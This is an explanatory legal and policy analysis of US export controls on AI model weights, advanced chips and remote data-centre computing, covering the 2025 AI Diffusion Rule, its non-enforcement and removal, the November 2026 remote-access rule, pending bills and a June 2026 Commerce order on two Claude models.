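Half of the rule concerned chips. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 allies, and left the strict controls on China in place. Most other countries each got a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and approved data-centre operators could import chips beyond that quota.

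The other half was a new control on model weights. BIS added an entry to its control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, covering the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more operations. An exporter needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would normally refuse one if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the United States and the 18 allies, which include Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

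BIS controlled the weights because the other parts of a model are easier to obtain. Developers often publish a model's architecture, and a competitor can reverse-engineer much of the rest, but producing new weights takes thousands of advanced chips. Someone who holds the weights can also copy them anywhere instantly and more easily remove the model's safeguards. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little.

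A licence exception allowed companies from the United States and the 18 allies to receive weights without a licence in any country outside Macau and Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China), if they stored the weights in a facility that met certain security conditions. An American developer could therefore have kept a copy of its model in its own data centre in India, but it would have needed a licence to give that copy to an Indian cloud company. Indian customers could still have used the model over the internet, because the rule put no new restrictions on access that did not transfer the weights.

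Export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. The rule exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country. A Chinese engineer on the staff of an American laboratory could therefore work with the weights without a licence, but the exemption did not cover a visiting researcher.

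The control also covered some foreign models, because weights trained on chips subject to American export rules came under those rules too. A developer in Abu Dhabi that trained a model on such chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a partner in Saudi Arabia, even if it had later fine-tuned the model on uncontrolled chips.

### A threshold tied to the best open model

BIS excluded open-weight models from the control. In January 2025 it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of publishing weights, including for small companies and safety researchers, outweighed the risks for the time being.

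The rule also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was free to download. This exclusion worked in three steps:

1. Find the most capable open-weight model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
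3. Exclude every closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

If a company, even a Chinese one, had published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold for closed models would have risen from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 without BIS amending the rule. Later improvements in training methods could not have lowered it again, because the rule did not let them change the estimate of how many operations matching the model would take. The thresholds in the state laws, by contrast, are fixed.

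A moving threshold makes sense for export controls, because a licence requirement cannot stop a foreign army from using a model it can download. It would make less sense in a safety law, because a dangerous model can cause an accident even if another is freely available.

Even as an export control, the exclusion had a weakness, because it compared models by training operations when it was meant to compare their abilities. BIS believed that closed developers had secret methods for getting more ability from the same compute. In the example, a developer with such methods might have used 2.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model well ahead of the best open one, and the exclusion would still have exempted it. Benchmarks can also miss the abilities that matter most here, such as helping with weapons.

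A developer also could not rely on its own calculation of the new number. It had to use guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if they had published any, or ask BIS to classify the model.

### Counting later training and generated data

The rule counted pretraining and all later training, including fine-tuning, but not collecting and selecting data. For a simple network, its formula was the same as the European Commission's.

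The rule treated modified open models more generously. A company could download one, train it further and keep the result closed without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation is the binding text.) For example, a company could have added 2 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 without a licence, but adding 6 × 10^25 would have exceeded both limits.

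The most unusual provision dealt with text that one model generates to train another. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the operations spent generating that data counted too. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, so did the operations used to train it. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 operations on a new model and a fifth of them go on text from its own closed model, which took 7 × 10^25 to train. Generating the text takes another 10^24:

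5 × 10^25 + 7 × 10^25 + 0.1 × 10^25 = 1.21 × 10^26

The new model would have been above the export threshold. Under New York's current law, only the first figure would count, so the model would be at half the threshold.

This provision probably also settled whether to count the computing a model uses to generate text during reinforcement learning, which California's SB 53 leaves unclear. The rule treated earlier versions of a model as a data-generating model, so on a natural reading that computing counted once the text passed the 10 per cent mark.

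### From publication to removal

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The rule takes effect, but companies do not yet have to comply |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule and plans to rescind it |
| 15 May 2025 | Most compliance duties begin on paper |
| 15 January 2026 | The security conditions for storing weights begin on paper |
| 26 February 2026 | The White House receives a replacement rule for review |
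| March 2026 | The Commerce Department withdraws the replacement |
| 12 May 2026 | The Government Accountability Office decides that the 2025 announcement was itself a rule |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS explains that the pause never covered an older licence requirement for chips |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS formally removes most of the rule |

The announcement came two days before companies were due to comply, so there was never a day on which BIS expected anyone to follow the new requirements. But the announcement was a press release and did not change the regulations. Commerce issued two versions of it, describing the rescission as "announced" on the web page and as "initiated" in a PDF dated a day earlier.

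The replacement was called "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Under its agenda entry, the replacement would rescind only "portions" of the old rule and replace them with a more streamlined framework. A company reading the entry in early 2026 could not tell whether the weights control would be rescinded. After Commerce withdrew the replacement, the old text stayed in the regulations for another eight months.

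### Whether the announcement was itself a rule

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announced rescission was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both chambers of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect, and gives Congress a quick procedure for rejecting it. If the announcement was a rule, Commerce had failed to submit it as required.

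Commerce replied that the press release only began the process of rescinding the Diffusion Rule and otherwise just informed the public how the department intended to use its enforcement discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) accepted the first point, finding that there was no final rescission to review because Commerce had not yet taken the steps needed to rescind the rule.

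GAO separately assessed the instruction not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. The instruction was complete, since Commerce had not asked for comments on it or described any further step. It met the legal definition of a rule because it applied to every company the Diffusion Rule covered, had future effect and changed official policy.

The harder question was whether the Act's exception for rules about an agency's own procedures applied. That exception covers only rules with no substantial effect on outsiders. Commerce pointed to a 2018 decision in which GAO had applied it to a "zero-tolerance" policy on prosecuting illegal entry. GAO answered that the prosecutors' policy had left the underlying law unchanged, while Commerce had set aside a whole scheme of licences, reports and exceptions. It also quoted Commerce's claim that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace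 and third parties". GAO therefore concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect.

The distinction from the earlier decision is weaker than GAO suggests, because the Diffusion Rule's legal duties also remained law. GAO's conclusion is still sound, because prosecutors who change their priorities still apply the law to someone, while Commerce had decided not to apply this rule to anyone, with no end date.

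GAO could not order Commerce to do anything, and BIS did not start enforcing the rule. A lawsuit would also have been difficult, because most courts read the Congressional Review Act as barring suits over an agency's failure to submit a rule. But the decision was awkward for companies, which were relying for protection on an announcement that GAO had concluded could not lawfully take effect yet.

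### What a careful company could rely on

When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some chip exporters wondered whether an older licence requirement still applied. Since November 2023, BIS had required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country, or in Macau, wherever the company operated. The exporters were unsure because the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the same paragraph as its new worldwide licence requirement.

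BIS answered a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the pause covered only the Diffusion Rule's new requirements and that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as a response to confusion in the industry, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) warned exporters not to rely only on where a recipient is located. By then, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia might already have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licences, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters.

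The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they already had "until further notice". Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the guidance did not define "bona fide operators". In the guidance, BIS also reminded readers how to disclose their own violations, which suggests that it thought some companies had committed them.

A company that exported model weights was in a better position because no control on weights by compute existed before January 2025, so BIS had no older requirement to revive. But the company could still rely only on a press release that conflicted with the text of the regulations. The press release also gave no protection against separate rules, such as sanctions and the controls on helping foreign weapons programmes.

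If a developer gave a closed model's weights to an Indian cloud company on 1 September 2025 without a licence, a later administration could in principle seek civil penalties until September 2030, because the usual federal time limit is five years. That is more than a year and a half into the next presidential term. Counsel should check whether Congress has lengthened the limit for export violations, as it did in 2024 for sanctions violations, which now have a ten-year limit. Removing the rule does not by itself end liability. In 1944 the Supreme Court allowed the government to prosecute sellers for breaking a wartime price regulation that had since been revoked.

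The developer would have good defences. Courts are reluctant to punish people who reasonably relied on an official assurance that their conduct was lawful. A criminal case would also require proof that the violation was wilful, which is hard to show when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had publicly told its staff not to enforce the rule. The government could reply that BIS promised only not to enforce the rule and never called unlicensed exports lawful, an argument with some force in a civil case, which does not require wilfulness. But BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinded the rule, records that the agency never enforced it, and a court would probably find it unfair to start enforcing it after that. The risk of a penalty for exporting weights therefore seems small, and much smaller than for a chip exporter who ignored the 2023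 requirement.

Private contracts may have been the more practical danger. Loan agreements, company sales and cloud contracts often include a promise to comply with all applicable export laws. A lender could argue that an unlicensed export broke that promise, because the regulation was still law and the promise did not depend on enforcement. The developer could answer that neither side had meant to include a requirement the government had publicly said it would not enforce, or that the breach was immaterial and cost the lender nothing. The result would depend on the wording, since a developer that promised to comply only "in all material respects" would have a stronger defense than one that made an absolute promise. A company could have avoided the argument by disclosing the issue before signing or by excluding requirements that an agency had announced it would not enforce.

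The sensible course during those eighteen months was to assume that the pause covered only what BIS had plainly included, and to keep evidence for everything else. For weights, that meant recording each model's total training compute, who received a copy and where they stored it, and saving the announcement as it read on the day of the export. Companies that did this should keep the records at least until the time limit has passed.

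### What survived

The November 2026 rule deleted ECCN 4E091, the worldwide licence requirement and several licence exceptions. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule. One is an exception for chip manufacturing, which lets private companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store such chips, but not to train AI models. The other is the worldwide reach of American jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore still be subject to American export rules wherever it is sent, though whether it needs a licence depends on other provisions, including the new controls on data centres in the same document.

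Since 19 November 2026, no amount of training compute has by itself made a model's weights subject to an export licence. Commerce can still restrict a particular model without relying on 4E091, as it did with two Claude models in June 2026.

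## Export controls on chips and data-centre computing power

The November 2026 rule that ended the licence requirement for model weights also tightened controls on the chips used to train models. The chip controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The EAR affect training runs through their hardware, because advanced chips stay under US jurisdiction after they leave the country, and moving them or changing their use can require a licence.

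A developer that trains its own models in the United States rarely needs a licence from BIS for its chips. But building a data centre in Malaysia, or renting out chips there as a cloud company, may require a licence long before anyone trains a large model.

### How to calculate a chip's TPP

The formula for total processing performance (TPP) is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

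A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, in the version made for large clusters, lists 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A footnote explains that this figure assumes sparsity, which the EAR exclude, as the 2024 reporting proposal did. An exporter therefore has to halve the advertised speed first:

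989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The result is the same with 8-bit numbers. An exporter who forgot to halve the speed would get 31,664 and put the chip in the wrong licensing category for China.

The two most important entries on the control list are ECCN 3A090, which covers chips, and ECCN 4A090, which covers computers and circuit boards that contain controlled chips. The main part of the first entry, 3A090.a, starts at a TPP of 4,800, according to National Law Review, just below the older A100's 4,992. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimetre is high enough, so a designer cannot avoid the control by splitting one large chip into several small ones. Because of 4A090, buying a whole server does not avoid the control either.

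BIS has already had to change these definitions once. The original October 2022 version applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia responded by selling chips with slower links in China, and BIS dropped the condition a year later. TPP is harder to design around because lowering it makes the chip itself slower.

### Sales to China since January 2026

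The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume it would refuse licences to send advanced chips to China or Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, qualifies for this review, as does AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200 does not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

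BIS can still refuse an application after review, and the applicant must meet several conditions in the rule. Making the chips must not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers. An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

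That last condition, the volume cap, protects American buyers from shortages but does little to limit what a single Chinese laboratory could train. If American customers had received 200,000 H200s, up to 100,000 could go to China. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that selling H200s to China improves its ability to develop frontier models and makes the controls harder to enforce.

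### Renting chips in another country

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one remotely, receiving the results of its calculations while the chip stayed where it was. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

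Southeast Asia became a centre for this business. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provided Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Smuggling chips into China was already illegal, but renting them out from Malaysia generally was not.

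The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. Country Group D:5 had 22 members in January 2025, including Russia, Iran, Iraq and Venezuela, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, but the list changes.

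News reports have described the rule inaccurately in two ways that could mislead an operator. The rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so the data centre can be in France. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) wrongly places the affected data centres in the embargoed countries. The licence requirement applies to the chips, and under the EAR a change in a chip's end use within a foreign country is a "transfer", even if the chip never moves. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises an article by the research firm of that name, wrongly says the rule treats remote access as an export.

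If a Malaysian operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve German customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese laboratory, the original sale was lawful, but the operator needs a licence for the change in customer. According to Morrison Foerster, this requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if they took no part in the original purchase. The operator also cannot rely on the EAR's usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts.

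The rule depends on an export or a foreign transfer, so it seems not to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary, which supports that reading. Oddly, an American cloud company could apparently serve these customers from Virginia without the licence it would need to provide the same service from Malaysia.

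Several other terms in the rule determine who needs a licence.

"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly likely, and the government can infer it when a person deliberately avoids the facts. A chip supplier cannot plead ignorance after shipping 5,000 H100s to an operator that advertises a large Chinese laboratory as its main customer. BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership or control from D:5 countries. A violation can bring a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, and up to 20 years in prison if it was wilful.

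The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. An operator that provides a Chinese customer with 400 H100s at each of two linked sites provides about 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold. If the sites are not linked, each provides about 6.3 million TPP and neither exceeds it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to D:5 customers from the rest.

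BIS's explanation leaves unclear whether to add separate customers together, because it refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. An operator with two unrelated Chinese customers, each using 400 chips, should check the wording of section 744.24 itself and add them together unless the text plainly says otherwise.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt. The exemption depends on what the chips are used for, but the same chips can also train a language model. A cloud operator often cannot see what a customer is running, so it would be wise to get a written commitment from the customer about how it will use the chips and to monitor for signs of a large training run, such as thousands of chips working together at a steady load for weeks. It is less clear how the rule treats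 a company that sells answers from a trained model, because its customers use the chips only indirectly and the rule covers "direct or indirect access".

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and applying by then is not enough. Federal agencies normally have up to 90 days to resolve an application, so an operator that applies in December could reach the deadline without an answer. BIS says operators who continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", which probably means they will struggle to buy more chips. A separate grace period lets certain shipments already on their way finish by 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

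### How low the threshold is

The EAR, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, calculate aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of every chip, so fewer chips fit under the new threshold with each generation.

| Chip | TPP | Chips that reach 12,000,000 TPP | TPP low enough for case-by-case review for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | About 2,400 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 | Yes |
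| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | About 570 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 330 | No |

At $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year to rent. At 40 per cent of peak speed they perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second:

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years

About 750 H100s running for a full year would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, slightly less than the European Union's threshold and less than a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s, roughly 43 times as many.

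Because TPP measures capacity, the length of a rental does not affect whether it exceeds the export threshold. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for five years stays below the threshold and can perform about 4.4 × 10^25 operations. If it rents 800 for a single day, it exceeds the threshold, although it can perform only about 2.7 × 10^22 operations.

BIS justifies the control partly by the danger of Chinese companies training advanced models, but the new threshold fits that reason poorly. In 2025 an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule allowed exports of up to 26,900,000 TPP per customer each year, more than twice the new threshold. The government notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* described such quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models".

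The threshold makes more sense as a limit on running models, which BIS also gives as a reason. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fits on two servers with eight H100s each. A customer with 760 chips could therefore run 47 copies at once, enough for a substantial hacking operation. A low threshold also makes it harder to split up a large order. Even so, if a Chinese laboratory rented 750 chips from each of 40 unconnected operators, it would have 30,000 chips without any operator needing a licence. Training one model across all those sites would be slow and difficult, but running finished models on them would be easy, since each copy can work alone. The rule may therefore be weakest against running models, even though that use best explains its threshold.

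### Licences for five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely to be used for diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule restored older licence requirements for three groups of countries, whose members include Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

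This requirement has no aggregate threshold. A French company needs a licence for eight H100s at its office in Singapore, while an American company does not need one for 8,000 there, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

That exemption may not cover American developers that rent computing power abroad. It applies to chips going to a recipient or end user that is headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is. If an American laboratory rents a cluster from a Malaysian company, the chips go to the Malaysian company, so the exemption would depend on arguing that the laboratory is the end user. The laboratory should settle this with its supplier before planning a training run that relies on chips that have not arrived.

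The rule also affects developers that design their own chips. Manufacturers must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer is on an approved list or other evidence rebuts the presumption. The rule removes some ways to rebut this presumption for designers in countries subject to a licence requirement, so a start-up in Singapore may now find it harder to get its chip made in Taiwan.

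### Training models for military or weapons use

A customer far below 12,000,000 TPP can still require a licence. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published a policy statement on the use of advanced chips to train AI models. The statement is guidance on how the EAR's older end-use controls, which are binding, apply when someone knows that a model trained for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau will help with weapons of mass destruction or serve a military intelligence agency.

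Under these controls, a supplier may need a licence to ship chips to a cloud provider that will use them for such training. The cloud provider may need one to start such training on chips it already has. "US persons" may need one to support the training in any way, even if they never handle an American chip. The term covers the same people and companies as in the 2024 reporting proposal, including American citizens who live abroad.

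An American engineer who works for a cloud company in Thailand could therefore break the law by helping a Chinese military intelligence contractor train a small model on 50 chips. The same duty applies to a data centre in Virginia, so American cloud companies still cannot serve every customer, despite the gap in section 744.24.

Cloud providers have no general duty to verify every foreign customer's identity, because Commerce never finalised its 2024 proposal to require it. But a provider that avoids asking questions may be treated as knowing the answers. BIS guidance lists warning signs for chip suppliers, such as a buyer that cannot show its data centre has enough power and cooling for the chips it ordered. A provider should record who its customers are, who ultimately owns them and what they say they are training, and it should stop and seek advice if the answers point to a military user.

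### The dispute over the November rule

BIS calls the remote-access control a "logical extension" of the existing ones. Since 2023, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary has needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, and it makes little sense to let the same subsidiary use an identical chip that someone else owns. This argument is persuasive whatever one thinks of the controls as a whole, because if companies can still rent chips without limit, a ban on buying them mainly changes who owns them. BIS also argues that the computing power could help with weapons design, cyberespionage and disinformation.

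Industry's objections are partly about cost. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, along with bank loans put on hold, according to AIAIAI.FYI. These are early figures from one firm, and delayed business may return if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants licences. SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese laboratories to do more of their training in China, which would help Chinese chipmakers. BIS has worried about such effects before, saying in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had tried not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade.

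Companies also object to how the rule treats past conduct. Morrison Foerster says that BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers. If those assertions are right, some operators may have broken the law while relying on their understanding of the 2009 position. These operators should take advice before applying for a licence, because the application will reveal their activities to BIS. Morrison Foerster expects the size of the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects for comments.

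A broader objection is that BIS may lack the power to regulate remote access at all. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give it that power, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had it. BIS can reply that it has regulated the chips, which are plainly within its authority, and not the computing service. That is probably the better argument, and courts give little weight to bills Congress has not passed. BIS's argument would be weaker if it tried to penalise an operator for a rental that involved no change in the use of any chip.

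The rule could also be suspended or withdrawn for political reasons. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, which is highly unusual for an export rule. On the day BIS released it for public inspection, President Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet China's leader. ABC News reports that Trump acknowledged that Treasury and Commerce disagreed over chip restrictions and said he understood both sides. BIS suspended its September 2025 interim final rule after six weeks, so a data-centre operator has reason to keep its old contracts and customer records in case BIS suspends this rule too.

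### Chip bills in Congress

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet or through cloud services. BIS could require a licence for the service itself, even when it is provided from data centres in the United States. The bill would not set a compute threshold for developers, and its effect would depend on the rules BIS wrote under it. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects that cloud companies would need to check customers more closely and keep records of individual transactions. A Senate version, S. 3519, has sponsors from both parties.

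Other Senate bills would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, have the Commerce Department track chips after export, and press allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Tracking would matter most to a data-centre operator because it could reveal that chips had moved to another site or country.

The annual defence authorisation bill is the most likely route into law for any of these ideas, because Congress passes one nearly every year and members attach unrelated measures to it. But negotiators can still remove those measures before the final vote, as they did in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, a part of the Senate's version that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. A chip provision in the pending defence bill has no legal force until the president signs the final text, so counsel should rely on that text and not on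 summaries of either chamber's version. The separate chip bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed them.

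## The June 2026 export order on two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The controls lasted 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Commerce imposed the controls by private letter, without publishing a rule or setting a compute threshold.

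### From the letter to its withdrawal

Anthropic had released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It required a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government had learned of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic disputed how serious it was.

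Americans could still lawfully use both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for all customers that evening, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Boston College's *Key Definitions* counts permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum as US persons, so the term "foreign person" covers fewer people than some summaries of the order suggest. A Chinese citizen with a green card could lawfully have used Fable 5, but a British colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

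Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, partly eased the restrictions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its main terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed the same. Under these terms, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version of the same model with stronger safeguards.

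Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give the government computing power for testing and research, along with expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

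No statute requires these commitments, but Lutnick said Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet them. The company would therefore risk more by abandoning them than by leaving an ordinary voluntary agreement.

### The two provisions Commerce cited

The order's legal form was an "is informed" letter to a single company. Egan writes in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Nvidia received letters about exports to China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Egan calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

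The order's first legal basis was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under the text published by BIS, a letter can require a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence "end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. An end user is an intelligence branch of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. An end use covers only support for such a branch through developing, making, operating or repairing military items.

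Commerce's better argument was therefore that a military intelligence agency might use the models itself. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter raised this risk. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the fear some factual basis, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on it.

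A ban on access for every foreigner is hard to describe as a control on "specific exports". Commerce could reply that the ban had to cover all foreigners because a Russian intelligence officer can pose online as a Canadian, but the officer can also pose as an American, and the order did not restrict Americans.

Applying for a licence would probably not have helped Anthropic, because BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial. The company got its models back by negotiating.

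The second legal basis was section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers emerging technologies. As reproduced by FindLaw, it lets Commerce impose interim controls, for example by telling one company that its exports need a licence. But this power covers only technology that the government has identified through the section's own process, which must involve several agencies and include a public comment period. Export rules are generally exempt from notice and comment, but that exemption does not clearly remove this comment requirement, because the export statute itself imposes it.

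In 2018 BIS asked for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. Commerce could cite that request, but asking about AI in general falls well short of identifying models like Fable 5 as a technology to control.

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the process, what criteria it had applied, and whether other developers would receive similar letters. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) cites section 4817(b)(2)(B), which is about levels of control, but the requirement for public comment is in subsection (a).

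### Is a model "technology"?

The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says model weights fit the regulations best because they are "the actual technology item itself". BIS had also classified some weights as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule. Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both describe that rule as already rescinded, but its text was still in the regulations in June 2026. The rule was not being enforced, and Commerce did not rely on it.

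The letter named the models, not just their weights. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce did not identify the item whose development, production or use required the models. The EAR's definition of "technology" mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and was probably not meant to cover chatbots.

### Is answering a prompt a "release"?

A letter can require a licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. For people abroad, the main question is whether the item itself leaves the United States. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the answer crosses the border, but the weights stay on the server. Copying the weights to a data centre in Canada would be an export in the ordinary sense.

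For people inside the United States, Commerce has to rely on the deemed-export rule. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* limits the rule to cases where a foreign person receives technology or source code (the version of a program that people write and read), and excludes object code (the version a computer runs). Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or receives it in an oral or written exchange.

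An ordinary user of Fable 5 sees neither the weights nor the source code. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Three BIS advisory opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion, and all were still on the bureau's website in June, according to Mayer Brown. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act is weaker support for it.

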